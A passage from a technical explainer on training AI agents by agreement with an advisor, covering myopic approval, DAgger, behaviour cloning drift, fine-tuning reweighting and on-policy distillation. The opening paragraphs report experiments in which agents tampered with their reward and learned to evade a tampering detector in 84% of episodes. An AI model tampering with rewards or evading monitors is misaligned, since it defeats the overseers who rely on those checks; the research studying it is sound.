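Agents trained with secure rewards had nothing to gain from tampering, so their 6% tampering rate is a baseline for accidental disturbance. Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. Most of the improvement came with the earlier change from ordinary reinforcement learning to myopic approval, but that change altered both the type of feedback and the discount factor, so the improvement can't be attributed to myopia alone. The myopic agents' behaviour still fits the theory, since they tampered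 only when they came across an opportunity on the way to the apples. The researchers also penalised ordinary agents using a trained tampering detector, but the agents learned to evade it and tampered in 84% of episodes.

The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to agreement rewards, because an action that changes the recommendation raises the reward for one answer and lowers it for another, rather than adding the same amount to both. Suppose that carrying out an action makes the advisor recommend it. In ordinary training, this influencing action always matches the advisor's recommendation, and so does the action the advisor originally recommended, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With decoupling, a query about the influencing action produces a match only if the agent actually carried that action out. Training therefore favours the original recommendation if the agent chooses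 the influencing action less than half the time, and the influencing action if the agent chooses it more often. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that decoupling may still work when such actions are rare enough.

Advisors who recommend actions have a simpler option. They can record their recommendation before the agent acts, because it doesn't depend on what the agent chooses. This prevents an action from influencing its own reward, but the agent has to wait for the advisor at every step.

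### The discount factor closest to imitation

A discount factor of zero makes an agent ignore everything beyond the next step. This is usually a serious handicap with an outcome reward, but much less of one with an agreement reward, because the recommendation already reflects any planning the advisor has done.

If the advisor is consistent and the agent can match every recommendation, the discount factor γ doesn't have to be zero. A value of 0.5 or less is enough to ensure that a deliberate miss can't raise the return, however long the agent could prolong the episode. A miss loses a reward of 1, and all the later rewards together are worth at most γ/(1 − γ), which is no more than 1 in that range.

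With an inconsistent advisor, no discount factor above zero guarantees that the agent will choose the advisor's most frequent recommendation in every task. Suppose the advisor recommends one action 51% of the time and another 49%. The second action leads to a state where the agent is certain to match the advisor, while the first leads to one where it has a 60% chance. Choosing the second lowers the expected reward by 0.02 now and raises it by 0.4 at the next step, which is worthwhile for any discount factor above 0.05.

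Agreement training is closest to imitation when the discount factor is zero. Even then, an agent with an exact-match reward learns to always give the advisor's most frequent recommendation, instead of matching how often the advisor gives each one. How much a discount factor of zero restricts the agent also depends on what counts as one action. A single high-level instruction can start a long sequence of smaller steps, and a discount factor of zero doesn't stop the agent from planning within that sequence.

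## DAgger: supplying the answer instead of paying for a match

With a discount factor of zero, an agent trained on agreement aims only to do what the advisor would do in each state the agent reaches. DAgger, a standard method in imitation learning, has the same aim but uses no reward. The agent acts, the advisor then gives the action it would have taken in each state the agent reached, and the agent trains on those answers. Papers on DAgger call the agent the learner and the advisor the expert. DAgger was designed to fix a weakness of behaviour cloning, in which small errors lead to larger ones.

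### Why behaviour cloning drifts

A cloned learner trains only on states the expert visited. An occasional mistake can take it to a state unlike any it trained on, where it is more likely to make another. A learner that drives a car, for instance, has few examples of how to steer back from the verge, because the expert seldom drifted towards it. Researchers call this mismatch between the training states and the states the learner reaches in use *covariate shift*.

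Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Each of the *T* steps in an episode has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy π, so lower is better. If the learner disagrees with the expert's policy $\pi^*$ in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, then

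$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of *T* is there because the learner has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, $T^2\epsilon$ is 100, which is the loss from getting every step wrong, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Some tasks are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. Suppose it is wrong 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous item. When it has to rely on its own previous output instead, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 0.5 mistakes in a sequence of 10 items and about 29 in a sequence of 100, which is more than 50 times as many.

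Language models on long tasks have an extra source of drift, because everything a model writes becomes part of its input at the next turn. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) converted the histories of student and expert coding agents into numerical vectors and found that the mismatch between them grew as the task went on.

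### Asking the expert about the learner's states

DAgger is short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task several times, and the learner trains on the record, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner performs the task itself.
3. For every state the learner reached, the expert gives the action it would have taken there. This answer is called a label.
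4. The new states and labels join the old ones in a single dataset.
5. The learner trains again on the whole dataset.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for many rounds, and the version that does best in a final test is the one to keep.

In step 2, the learner takes its own action whatever the expert answers, so its mistakes lead to the same states they would in real use. In a variant, the expert takes control at some steps, with a probability that shrinks from round to round. This can help early on, when a poor learner may wander into states that a better one would never see. Still, Ross and colleagues found that the version with no expert control after the first round often works best in practice.

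In the two-step example, if the learner still occasionally goes right, DAgger also queries the expert about the position it reaches. The expert answers x, so the learner learns to reliably collect a payoff of 2 where y would have yielded 10.

DAgger produces more labels than the original record contains, so its gains could come from the extra data alone. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tested this with a robot that retrieves objects from piles. In this task, where the labels came from mattered more than how many there were. The robot succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes with 26,373 labels from the expert's states, and in 87.8% with the same number from the learner's states. More than four times as many labels from the expert's states raised the success rate only to 78.8%, while DAgger reached 90.7% with that many.

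Labels for the states a learner visits don't help if it can't do the task for some other reason. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), cloned models scored 0% on two tasks that involved tracking animals in recordings. They still scored 0% after DAgger, and all 60 test runs hit the limit of 500 steps. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the tasks rather than drift, but the trial of DAgger was small, with only 50 new recordings per task.

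### A guarantee relative to the expert

After enough rounds, DAgger produces at least one policy π that satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon + \text{a constant}$$

ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the states collected over all the rounds, most of which the learner reached by its own actions, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to *uT*.

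The proof replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time, starting from the end of the episode. Each replacement changes nothing if both would choose the same action, and otherwise improves performance by at most *u*. The learner departs from the expert about *Tε* times per episode, so the total difference in performance is at most *uTε*.

How much this bound improves on the one for cloning depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Suppose a wrong action adds at most 5 to the total cost (*u* = 5) because the expert would soon be back on course. Over 100 steps with a 1% error rate, the learner's cost then exceeds the expert's by at most 5, compared with 100 in the bound for cloning. If a single mistake is irreversible, like driving off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. If the only cost is disagreement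 with the expert, *u* is at most 1.

The guarantee is relative to the expert. With an error rate of zero, the learner's cost matches the expert's, which may be far above the lowest possible. In the two-step example, a learner with no errors gets 5. A learner that makes errors could still do better than the expert. The proof allows for every departure to add *u* to the cost, but a departure from a mediocre expert may lower it. DAgger can't identify such departures because its labels don't include the costs of other actions. AggreVaTe, a later method by two of the same researchers, trains on those costs instead.

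### Does cloning need fixing?

For more than a decade, the usual theoretical argument for DAgger was that its error grows with $T$ rather than $T^2$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the error of ordinary cloning can also grow linearly in $T$ when cloning maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions and the expert always gives the same answer in the same state.

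This is consistent with the older bound, which takes the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues ask what error rate a certain number of demonstrations will produce. If the learner uses the same parameters at every step, *n* demonstrations of *T* steps provide *nT* examples of a single policy, and the error rate falls roughly in proportion to $1/(nT)$. Substituting this into $T^2\epsilon$ gives $T/n$, multiplied by a factor that depends on how many policies the learner chooses between. Doubling the length of the task therefore doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it.

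The result relies on the learner being able to represent the expert's policy exactly. A small model that copies a much larger one usually can't, so its error rate eventually stops falling, even with more demonstrations, and the gap between its performance and the expert's can then grow as $T^2$ again. In that case, it may still be worthwhile to ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches.

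The result also carries over poorly to robots, whose actions are often continuous, such as angles and forces. A learner can choose "left" exactly as the expert does, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) has negative results for this setting. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), these results show that errors can grow exponentially over an episode and that no change to the learning procedure alone will prevent this. The second paper's remedies are to have the learner commit to several actions at a time and to collect demonstrations that explore more widely.

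### DAgger for language-model agents

Coding agents work over dozens of turns, searching files, editing them and running tests, and a mistake in an early turn can ruin the rest. Lauffer and colleagues had a student model start each task, then handed the task to an expert model at a random turn. In one case, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert took over, found it and fixed it. They then trained the student on the expert's part of each attempt whose final program passed its tests.

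This method differs from DAgger in that the expert finishes the task instead of labeling the student's turns. Lauffer and colleagues chose this because they wanted to discard failed attempts, and a single recommended action can't be tested on its own. However, DAgger's guarantee no longer applies, since many of the training states come from the expert. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the method improved on ordinary cloning by a relative 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The larger model solved 40.0% of the problems. An earlier model of the same size, trained on full expert attempts, solved 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2%, so part of the apparent progress may come from test conditions.

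*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher is chosen less often as training goes on. Whoever acts, the teacher labels the turn with the action it would take, and the student trains on all of these labels. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems that two small models solved after different kinds of training.

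| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The models trained with the outcome reward were at a disadvantage because they trained on only 293 problems, while the others trained on more than 2,000. On-policy distillation is the most informative comparison because it scores the student's own text by the probability the teacher assigns to it. DAgger leads it by 17 or 18 problems out of 466 for each model.

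The researchers also measured how far each student's probabilities were from the teacher's in states the student itself had reached. The cloned student's KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training. The DAgger student's fell to about 0.10 and stayed there, as the theory of drift would predict.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because the teacher also took some of the turns during DAgger and none during distillation. The teacher's turns probably matter a great deal early on, when a weak student working alone rarely makes useful progress. After 3,000 training samples, DAgger's student solved 20% of a smaller test set and the distilled student 13%. The earlier experiment with shortened lists is a cleaner test, because the student wrote all the text under both methods. In that experiment, showing the teacher's choice worked far faster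 than grading.

### The same target, a weaker push

DAgger and an on-policy agreement reward both train an agent in the states it reaches itself. If the advisor is consistent and optimisation is myopic, they also have the same optimum, which is to take the recommended action $a^*$ in every state. But DAgger gives the agent $a^*$, while the reward indicates only whether the agent's action matched it.

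As explained earlier, the reward pushes the agent in the same direction as a label would, but more weakly. The expected reward in a given state is simply $\pi(a^* \mid s)$. Since $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \nabla\pi(a^* \mid s) = \pi(a^* \mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a^* \mid s)$$

A label gives $\nabla\log\pi(a^* \mid s)$, without the probability in front. An exact-match reward gives the same update when the agent guesses $a^*$, but no update when it guesses wrong, because the reward is then 0. Its expected update includes the probability because the agent learns from the right answer only when it has already guessed it.

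Suppose the agent gives the recommended action a probability of 0.001. If it learns only from a reward for matching, it needs 1,000 tries on average to find the first match, and there is a 37% chance that it still won't have found one after 1,000 tries. A label moves the agent toward the recommended action from the first try. Averaged over many tries, the reward's effect is 1,000 times weaker than the label's.

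The gap between training on the reward and training on labels narrows as the agent improves. In a simple case, a state has two actions, and training adjusts a single number that determines their probabilities. If both methods follow their average updates in small steps of the same size, training on the reward takes about 128 times as many steps as training on labels to raise the probability of the advisor's action from 0.001 to 0.5, but only about 1.3 times as many to raise it from 0.5 to 0.9. Almost all the extra steps come at the beginning, while the agent usually disagrees with its advisor.

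Practical algorithms often compare several attempts and reinforce those that did better than average. A failed attempt then produces an update too, but only if another attempt succeeded. If each of eight attempts has a 0.001 probability of success, all eight fail more than 99% of the time, and the agent then learns nothing. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this "gradient starvation" and describes supervised fine-tuning as avoiding it by replacing the small probability of success with 1.

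An agent that maximises its total agreement may seek out states where the advice is easy to match, as the previous section described. Another advantage of DAgger's labels is that training on them avoids this problem. Each round treats the collected states as fixed data, so the learner can lower its error only by changing its answers in those states. This holds even though DAgger's formal goal is to find the policy with the lowest error in the states that policy visits, which would seem to reward visiting easier states.

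A reward is still useful when the recommendation doesn't specify everything the agent must produce. Deng and colleagues' model wrote out its own reasoning before each step of a solution, but the expert's record contained no such reasoning. Rewarding the step also reinforces whatever reasoning led to it, whereas a label would train only the step. A reward for matching in meaning can also accept many wordings of a reply besides the one in the label.

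### Fine-tuning as a divided reward

Reversing the calculation shows that supervised fine-tuning is reinforcement learning with a match reward divided by the model's own probability of the matching answer. Wu and colleagues start from this identity. Their method described earlier, which removes the divisor, is called Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT).

Besides improving the small Qwen model, DFT raised the average mathematics scores of the other four models tested by more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Its gains ranged from 3.46 points for a small LLaMA model, which gained 2.05 from ordinary fine-tuning, to 15.90 for a larger Qwen model, which gained 2.37. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes lowered scores on difficult problems. It reduced the small Qwen model's OlympiadBench score from 15.88 to 12.63, while DFT raised it to 27.08.

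A less prominent result fits the calculation better. An exact-match reward for a written solution would be given only if the whole solution matched, so the right multiplier would be the probability of the entire text. When Wu and colleagues used this multiplier, the small Qwen model averaged 15.75, slightly below its 15.92 before training. With the token-by-token version, it averaged 31.58. Even if a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of all 200 is less than one in a billion, so the training update almost disappears. DFT works because it rewards one token at a time, with the expert's text supplied up to that point.

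*One-Token Rollout* (2025) makes the reward explicit. At each position, the model samples several candidates for the next token and earns a reward for those that match the reference. If wrong guesses carry no penalty, the average update is the same as DFT's. With a penalty, the model also learns to avoid the plausible wrong tokens it sampled.

Wu and colleagues report that DFT failed on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They explain that DFT reinforces answers the model already gives high probability. A fact the model hasn't learned is by definition an improbable answer, and a match reward barely raises its probability.

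### What other papers dispute

Most later work accepts the algebra. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) strengthens the case for DFT by proving that DFT maximises a tighter lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective than ordinary fine-tuning. The disagreements are about how much DFT helps and whether the divisor really causes the problem.

*GFT* repeated the comparison on the small Qwen model and found a much smaller benefit from DFT. On AMC23, Wu and colleagues had reported 18.75 for ordinary fine-tuning and 38.13 for DFT, while *GFT* reported 31.25 and 36.40. DFT scored about the same in both papers, so most of the difference comes from the higher score for ordinary fine-tuning in *GFT*. On another benchmark, Minerva Math, ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly higher than DFT. *GFT*'s own method multiplies the update by the probability only when that probability is below a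 threshold, and otherwise leaves the update unchanged.

DFT's weights come from the model in training, which creates a feedback loop. A token the model already gives high probability gets a large weight and becomes more probable still. *PriFT* (2026) found that DFT drove such tokens close to certainty and left improbable ones suppressed, more so than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper recommends taking the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) mentions ForTIFAI, a method that does nearly the opposite of DFT by weakening the updates for tokens the model is already confident about. Its purpose is to stop models from degrading when they train repeatedly on generated text.

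The right weighting seems to depend on the data. In controlled tests with synthetic problems, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT can outperform ordinary fine-tuning when there are too few examples for their difficulty, but struggles to fit highly complex data. *InfoSFT* (2026) warns that when a question has several good answers, pushing the probability of every recorded answer towards 1 can overfit the model to individual examples and miss the range of answers experts would give.

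It is also unclear whether the divisor causes instability in the way its critics describe. *GFT* calls the effect "gradient explosion" because $1/\pi$ has no upper limit. But ordinary fine-tuning starts from the expert's answer instead of sampling one and dividing by its probability, and the probability cancels. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* gives the resulting push on the recommended token's score as $1-\pi$, which cannot exceed 1. Improbable tokens do get the strongest pushes, and these can overwrite useful knowledge when the expert's choice was arbitrary or wrong. That is a reason to reconsider the weights, even though the pushes are bounded. The paper adds that a positive weight can weaken or strengthen a push towards a bad example but never reverse it.

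The divisor appears only because someone other than the model wrote the answers. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on its own plans, keeping only those a checker had found valid, and repeated this for five generations. The number of problems solved roughly tripled in two planning domains and quintupled in a third. They prove that the update points in the same direction as a reinforcement learning update with a reward of 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise. No division is needed because the model's own answers already appear in proportion to their probabilities, whereas an expert's answer appears every time, however improbable it is under the model.

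Fine-tuning can also be interpreted without a match reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, it is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Under this interpretation, there is no faulty reward to correct. If both interpretations are valid, we can't show from the algebra that the divisor is a mistake, so the case for DFT depends on its results.

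Li, Qiang and colleagues compare training methods by where the states come from, who chooses the action that training reinforces, and how much weight that action gets. The methods in this section can be compared in the same way.

| Method | States come from | Reinforced action comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | expert | expert | 1 |
| DFT | expert | expert | the learner's probability of the action |
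| DAgger | increasingly the learner | expert | 1 |
| Exact-match reward | learner | learner | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 |

DFT changes only the weights in behaviour cloning, and DAgger changes only the states. Combining them would give the average update of a myopic exact-match reward, calculated from the expert's labels without the agent having to guess. Anyone who can see the advisor's recommendation can therefore get the effect of this reward without trial and error, and can also give more weight than the reward would to recommendations the agent is unlikely to choose. The extra weight helps when the agent needs to learn the recommendation, but does harm when the advisor is mistaken.

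## Policy distillation: the teacher's probabilities as a reward

A DAgger label names a single action. A neural network advisor can provide more information, because it computes a probability for every available action before choosing one. *Policy distillation* trains a student to match these probabilities. Suppose that in some state a teacher driving a car would brake with probability 0.8 and swerve with probability 0.2. The label would usually be "brake", but the student can also learn from the probabilities that swerving is a reasonable second choice and that accelerating isn't.

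### Origins in Atari games

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method with Atari video games. The teachers were deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action instead of its probability. To get probabilities, the researchers divided each value by a number, the temperature, and applied a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, two actions worth 5.00 and 5.02 get almost equal probabilities. At 0.01, the temperature the researchers chose, the better action gets a probability of 0.88.

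"Policy Distillation" also tested two simpler targets, the teacher's raw values and its best action. In the game Breakout, students that copied the raw values reached 34% of the teacher's score, those that copied only the best action reached 78%, and those that copied the teacher's probabilities reached 95%. Small differences in value often decide which action is best, but they hardly affect the error when a student copies raw values. Copying only the best action exaggerates these differences, because it treats a slightly better action as the only right one.

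Students could be much smaller than their teachers. Across ten games, students with a quarter of the teachers' parameters scored higher than the teachers on average, and students with a fifteenth of the parameters did about as well as the teachers. Rusu and colleagues suspect that the teachers needed large networks to learn by trial and error, but not to play well afterwards.

The teacher played all the games in the training data, as in behaviour cloning. By 2019 there were dozens of other versions. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared them on 1,000 random grid mazes. Students that chose their own moves during training matched the teacher in about a third as many steps as students that trained on the teacher's moves.

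Some versions used the teacher's probabilities only to calculate a reward for the action the student had sampled. These learned far more slowly when the researchers increased the number of possible actions from four to about 4,000, as usually happens when a learner is rewarded only for its guesses. Versions that showed the student all the probabilities still worked well. Developers now commonly use the reward version for language models, even though a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens.

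Policy distillation works because a trained language model's guesses are already good. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared a student and a teacher at 5.24 million positions in the student's solutions to mathematics problems. The two models had the same most probable next token at about 86% of positions. At most of the others, the teacher's most probable token ranked second or third for the student.

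### Forward and reverse KL

A student can match its teacher's probabilities in two ways that differ in which mistakes cost most. *Forward KL* is the KL divergence with the teacher's probabilities first, and *reverse KL* puts the student's first:

$$\text{forward} = \sum_a \pi_T(a)\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_S(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_a \pi_S(a)\log\frac{\pi_S(a)}{\pi_T(a)}$$

Both are zero when student and teacher are identical. With only two actions, braking and swerving, they compare like this:

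| Teacher swerves | Student swerves | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.1% of the time | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% of the time | 20% of the time | 0.22 | 0.88 |

In the first row, the student almost never swerves, though the teacher does so regularly. Forward KL weights this gap by the teacher's probability of 0.2, while reverse KL weights it by the student's 0.001. If the student never swerved, forward KL would be infinite, but reverse KL would be only 0.22. In the second row, the student often does something the teacher almost never does, and reverse KL is larger.

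The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when a student is too small to match its teacher exactly. Forward KL favours a student that spreads its probability over everything the teacher might do, while reverse KL favours one that concentrates on some of the teacher's behaviour and leaves out the rest, which researchers call mode-seeking. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that, in language models, forward KL made students' choices more varied and reverse KL made them less varied, with every teacher and regardless of whether student or teacher wrote the training text. The choice of KL had two to three times as large an effect on this variety as who wrote the text.

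### A reward for each token

*On-policy distillation* usually minimises reverse KL. The student writes a response, and each token $y_t$ earns

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t) = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

where $c_t$ is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. The reward is positive if the teacher finds the token more probable than the student does. Because the student samples its tokens from $\pi_S$, the average reward at any position is

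$$\sum_y \pi_S(y \mid c_t)\log\frac{\pi_T(y \mid c_t)}{\pi_S(y \mid c_t)} = -\,\text{reverse KL}$$

Suppose the student brakes half the time and swerves half the time, while the teacher gives braking a probability of 0.8 and swerving 0.2. Braking earns log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and swerving earns log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The average reward is −0.22, the negative of the reverse KL. As training makes braking more common, its reward shrinks. When the student's probabilities match the teacher's, both actions earn 0, which is the highest average reward the student can get.

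The second term, the student's own log-probability, makes the student copy the teacher's proportions. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a student rewarded with the teacher's log-probability alone learns to always take the teacher's most probable action. Without the second term, always braking would earn −0.22 on average and an exact copy of the teacher would earn −0.50. With it, always braking still earns −0.22, but the exact copy earns 0.

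The reward for an action therefore depends on how often the student takes it, unlike an ordinary reward. According to *KL for a KL* (2026), training programs usually treat the reward as a fixed number when they calculate an update. This doesn't bias the result, because the part they ignore averages to zero. Yang and colleagues showed that the same objective can be written as a reward for resembling the teacher minus an equally weighted penalty for departing from a reference model. They increased the weight on the reward, a method called reward extrapolation, to outperform their specialists.

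### What the usual version leaves out

The expected sum of the rewards over a response is minus the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole responses. To minimise that exactly, training must credit each token with its own reward and all the later ones, since a token affects everything written after it. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, write this credit as a sum:

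$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

The usual version sets the discount factor to zero, so it keeps only $r_t$. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this gives an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL gradient at each position considered separately, but generally a biased one for the whole response.

If there is one teacher and the student can represent its policy, both versions have the same optimum, which is the teacher's policy. A theorem in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) implies that the optima can differ when there are several teachers. Suppose two equally weighted teachers each start with A half the time and B half the time. After A, they agree completely on the next token. After B, one gives x a probability of 90% and y 10%, and the other does the reverse. A student trained with a discount factor of zero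 starts with A half the time, as both teachers do. Under the full objective, it starts with A 62.5% of the time, because it can't match both teachers after B. Any agent that plans for future agreement has this incentive to seek out states where agreement is easy, and a discount factor of zero removes it.

A second advantage is stability. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives upper limits on the noise in each version's updates. Doubling a response's length raises the limit fourfold for the usual version and sixteenfold for the full one. Language models often write thousands of tokens, so the usual version may give a better update even though it is biased.

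Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training a student on the states it visits, without penalizing its actions for later mismatches with the teacher, doesn't in general follow the gradient of any objective. In simple tasks, the student still converges to the teacher's policy. But when they added a task reward and used a student that couldn't distinguish two states the teacher could, the student's policy cycled indefinitely. Penalizing each action for the mismatches that followed it stopped the cycling.

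### The current recipe and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by an AI company, describes a recipe that many later papers follow:

1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher processes each response once, computing the probability it would have given to every token.
3. The reward for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
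4. A policy-gradient update with a discount factor of zero makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

Generating text is the part of using a large model that takes the most compute, and here the small student generates all the text. The company tried discount factors above zero and found no improvement.

It started with a Qwen3 model of 8 billion parameters that scored 60% on the 2024 AIME problems after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company estimated that more fine-tuning would have cost 9 to 30 times as much for the same gain, depending on whether the cost of generating the teacher's answers is included. The estimate extrapolates a trend to 2 million prompts, so it could be well off. Qwen's developers had measured the costs of two methods directly:

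| Training | AIME 2024 score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

These figures leave out the computation used to train the teacher, so distillation is only this efficient when a teacher already exists. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled it into a copy of the original model. The copy matched the trained model in fewer than 10 steps. According to the company, reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, whereas distillation only has to copy the strategy found.

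In another example from the post, the student ended up knowing things its teacher didn't. The company trained a chat model on its internal documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36% but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original chat model then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the score on company questions to 41%. The distillation prompts had nothing to do with the documents, so the reward didn't penalize the student for knowing more about them than its teacher. An agreement reward trains the student to copy its teacher only in the situations used for training, and the student resembles its teacher in other situations only as far as that behaviour carries over.

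On-policy distillation is now common. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the open-weight models whose developers use it.

The size of the reward doesn't always reflect what matters for the task. Fang and colleagues found that in a student's mathematics solutions, the gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities was on average 3.5 times as large for style tokens, such as headings and linking phrases, as for mathematical ones. Mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, so they still received more of the feedback in total. But a student can get large penalties for expressing a correct idea in its own words. Fang and colleagues used the teacher only to decide whether to reinforce or discourage a token, and set the strength of the update by how far the student's preferences had changed since pretraining. This improved average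 scores by 7.8 to 10.4 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

### Rewarding similar steps

Sometimes only the advisor's text is available, not its probabilities. The similarity reward that Deng and colleagues used, described earlier, requires only text. Their method, Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL), used DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, as the expert. In each training exercise, the model is given a question and the expert's first few steps, and has to write the next step.

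Each exercise ends after one step, so the model has no later rewards to plan for. The states come from the expert, as in behaviour cloning, and the model never practises recovering from its own mistakes. The table shows average scores on four mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's reasoning | 16.6 |
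| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Outcome reward, starting from the expert's partial solutions | 26.6 |
| Similarity reward for a whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity reward for each step (SRL) | 27.6 |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

The agreement reward may not account for all of SRL's 3-point gain. An outcome reward alone led to no improvement, but it led to a 2-point gain when the model started from the expert's partial solutions, still without any reward for agreement. Deng and colleagues also filtered out exercises on which all of the model's attempts earned nearly the same reward, since these provide little to learn from. Without this filter, SRL's average was 24.7, practically the same as before training.

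They also trained a coding model on commands from an expert agent. Given the right files to edit, it fixed 14.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 5.8% before training. A model fine-tuned from the same starting point fixed 8.4%, but another project trained it on different data.

These results don't test whether an agreement reward keeps a student from surpassing its teacher, because the students are so far below their teacher. Thinking Machines Lab mentions an older Qwen model of the same size that scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 800,000 of R1's responses. Deng and colleagues' model averaged 13.2% on the same problems after SRL, so a student of this size could clearly have learned much more from R1. The 28.3 isn't evidence that agreement training can take a student past its teacher either, since the last stage of training rewarded correct answers. The experiment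 does show that a model can learn to answer more questions correctly from a reward computed without checking its answers.

### Which mistakes the student copies

A student that copies its teacher's skills may also copy its mistakes. In Li and colleagues' experiment with shortened lists, described earlier, forward KL showed the student the teacher's choice, while reverse KL graded the student's own choice. Within 42 steps, only forward KL passed on the mistake to any real extent. The results were similar for teachers that repeated an item and for two kinds of mistake in database queries.

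Under reverse KL, the push towards a token depends on how often the student already chooses it. Li and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. A smaller change to the student doesn't explain the result, because at ten times the learning rate reverse KL changed the model's parameters more than forward KL did, but still raised the error rate by less than 1 point, compared with about 23 for forward KL. Nor does the student's failure to sample the mistake, because almost nothing transferred in 42 steps even when they calculated the exact average update over all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary, which involves no sampling.

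Reverse KL only delays the mistake, because its optimum is still the teacher's policy. In the longer, 210-step runs, all 5 students trained with the exact update learned the mistake, compared with 3 of 8 trained on sampled rewards. Students that made the mistake in 0.05% of their outputs before training didn't learn it within 42 steps, while those that made it in 0.11% reached at least half the teacher's rate.

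A teacher's mistake can also spread to the student through a related habit. In one test, the student often continued past the end of the list but never stopped early. Feedback from a teacher that stopped early corrected this habit, but the student then stopped too early in 9% of its outputs. A teacher without the flaw corrected the same habit and caused almost no early stopping.

Ordinary tests can miss such mistakes because evaluators often have a model choose its most probable token every time, which hides a mistake it makes a fifth of the time. Under this kind of test, nearly all of the Qwen3 students' outputs looked correct even when the students made the mistake as often as the teacher. Li and colleagues recommend checking sampled outputs too.

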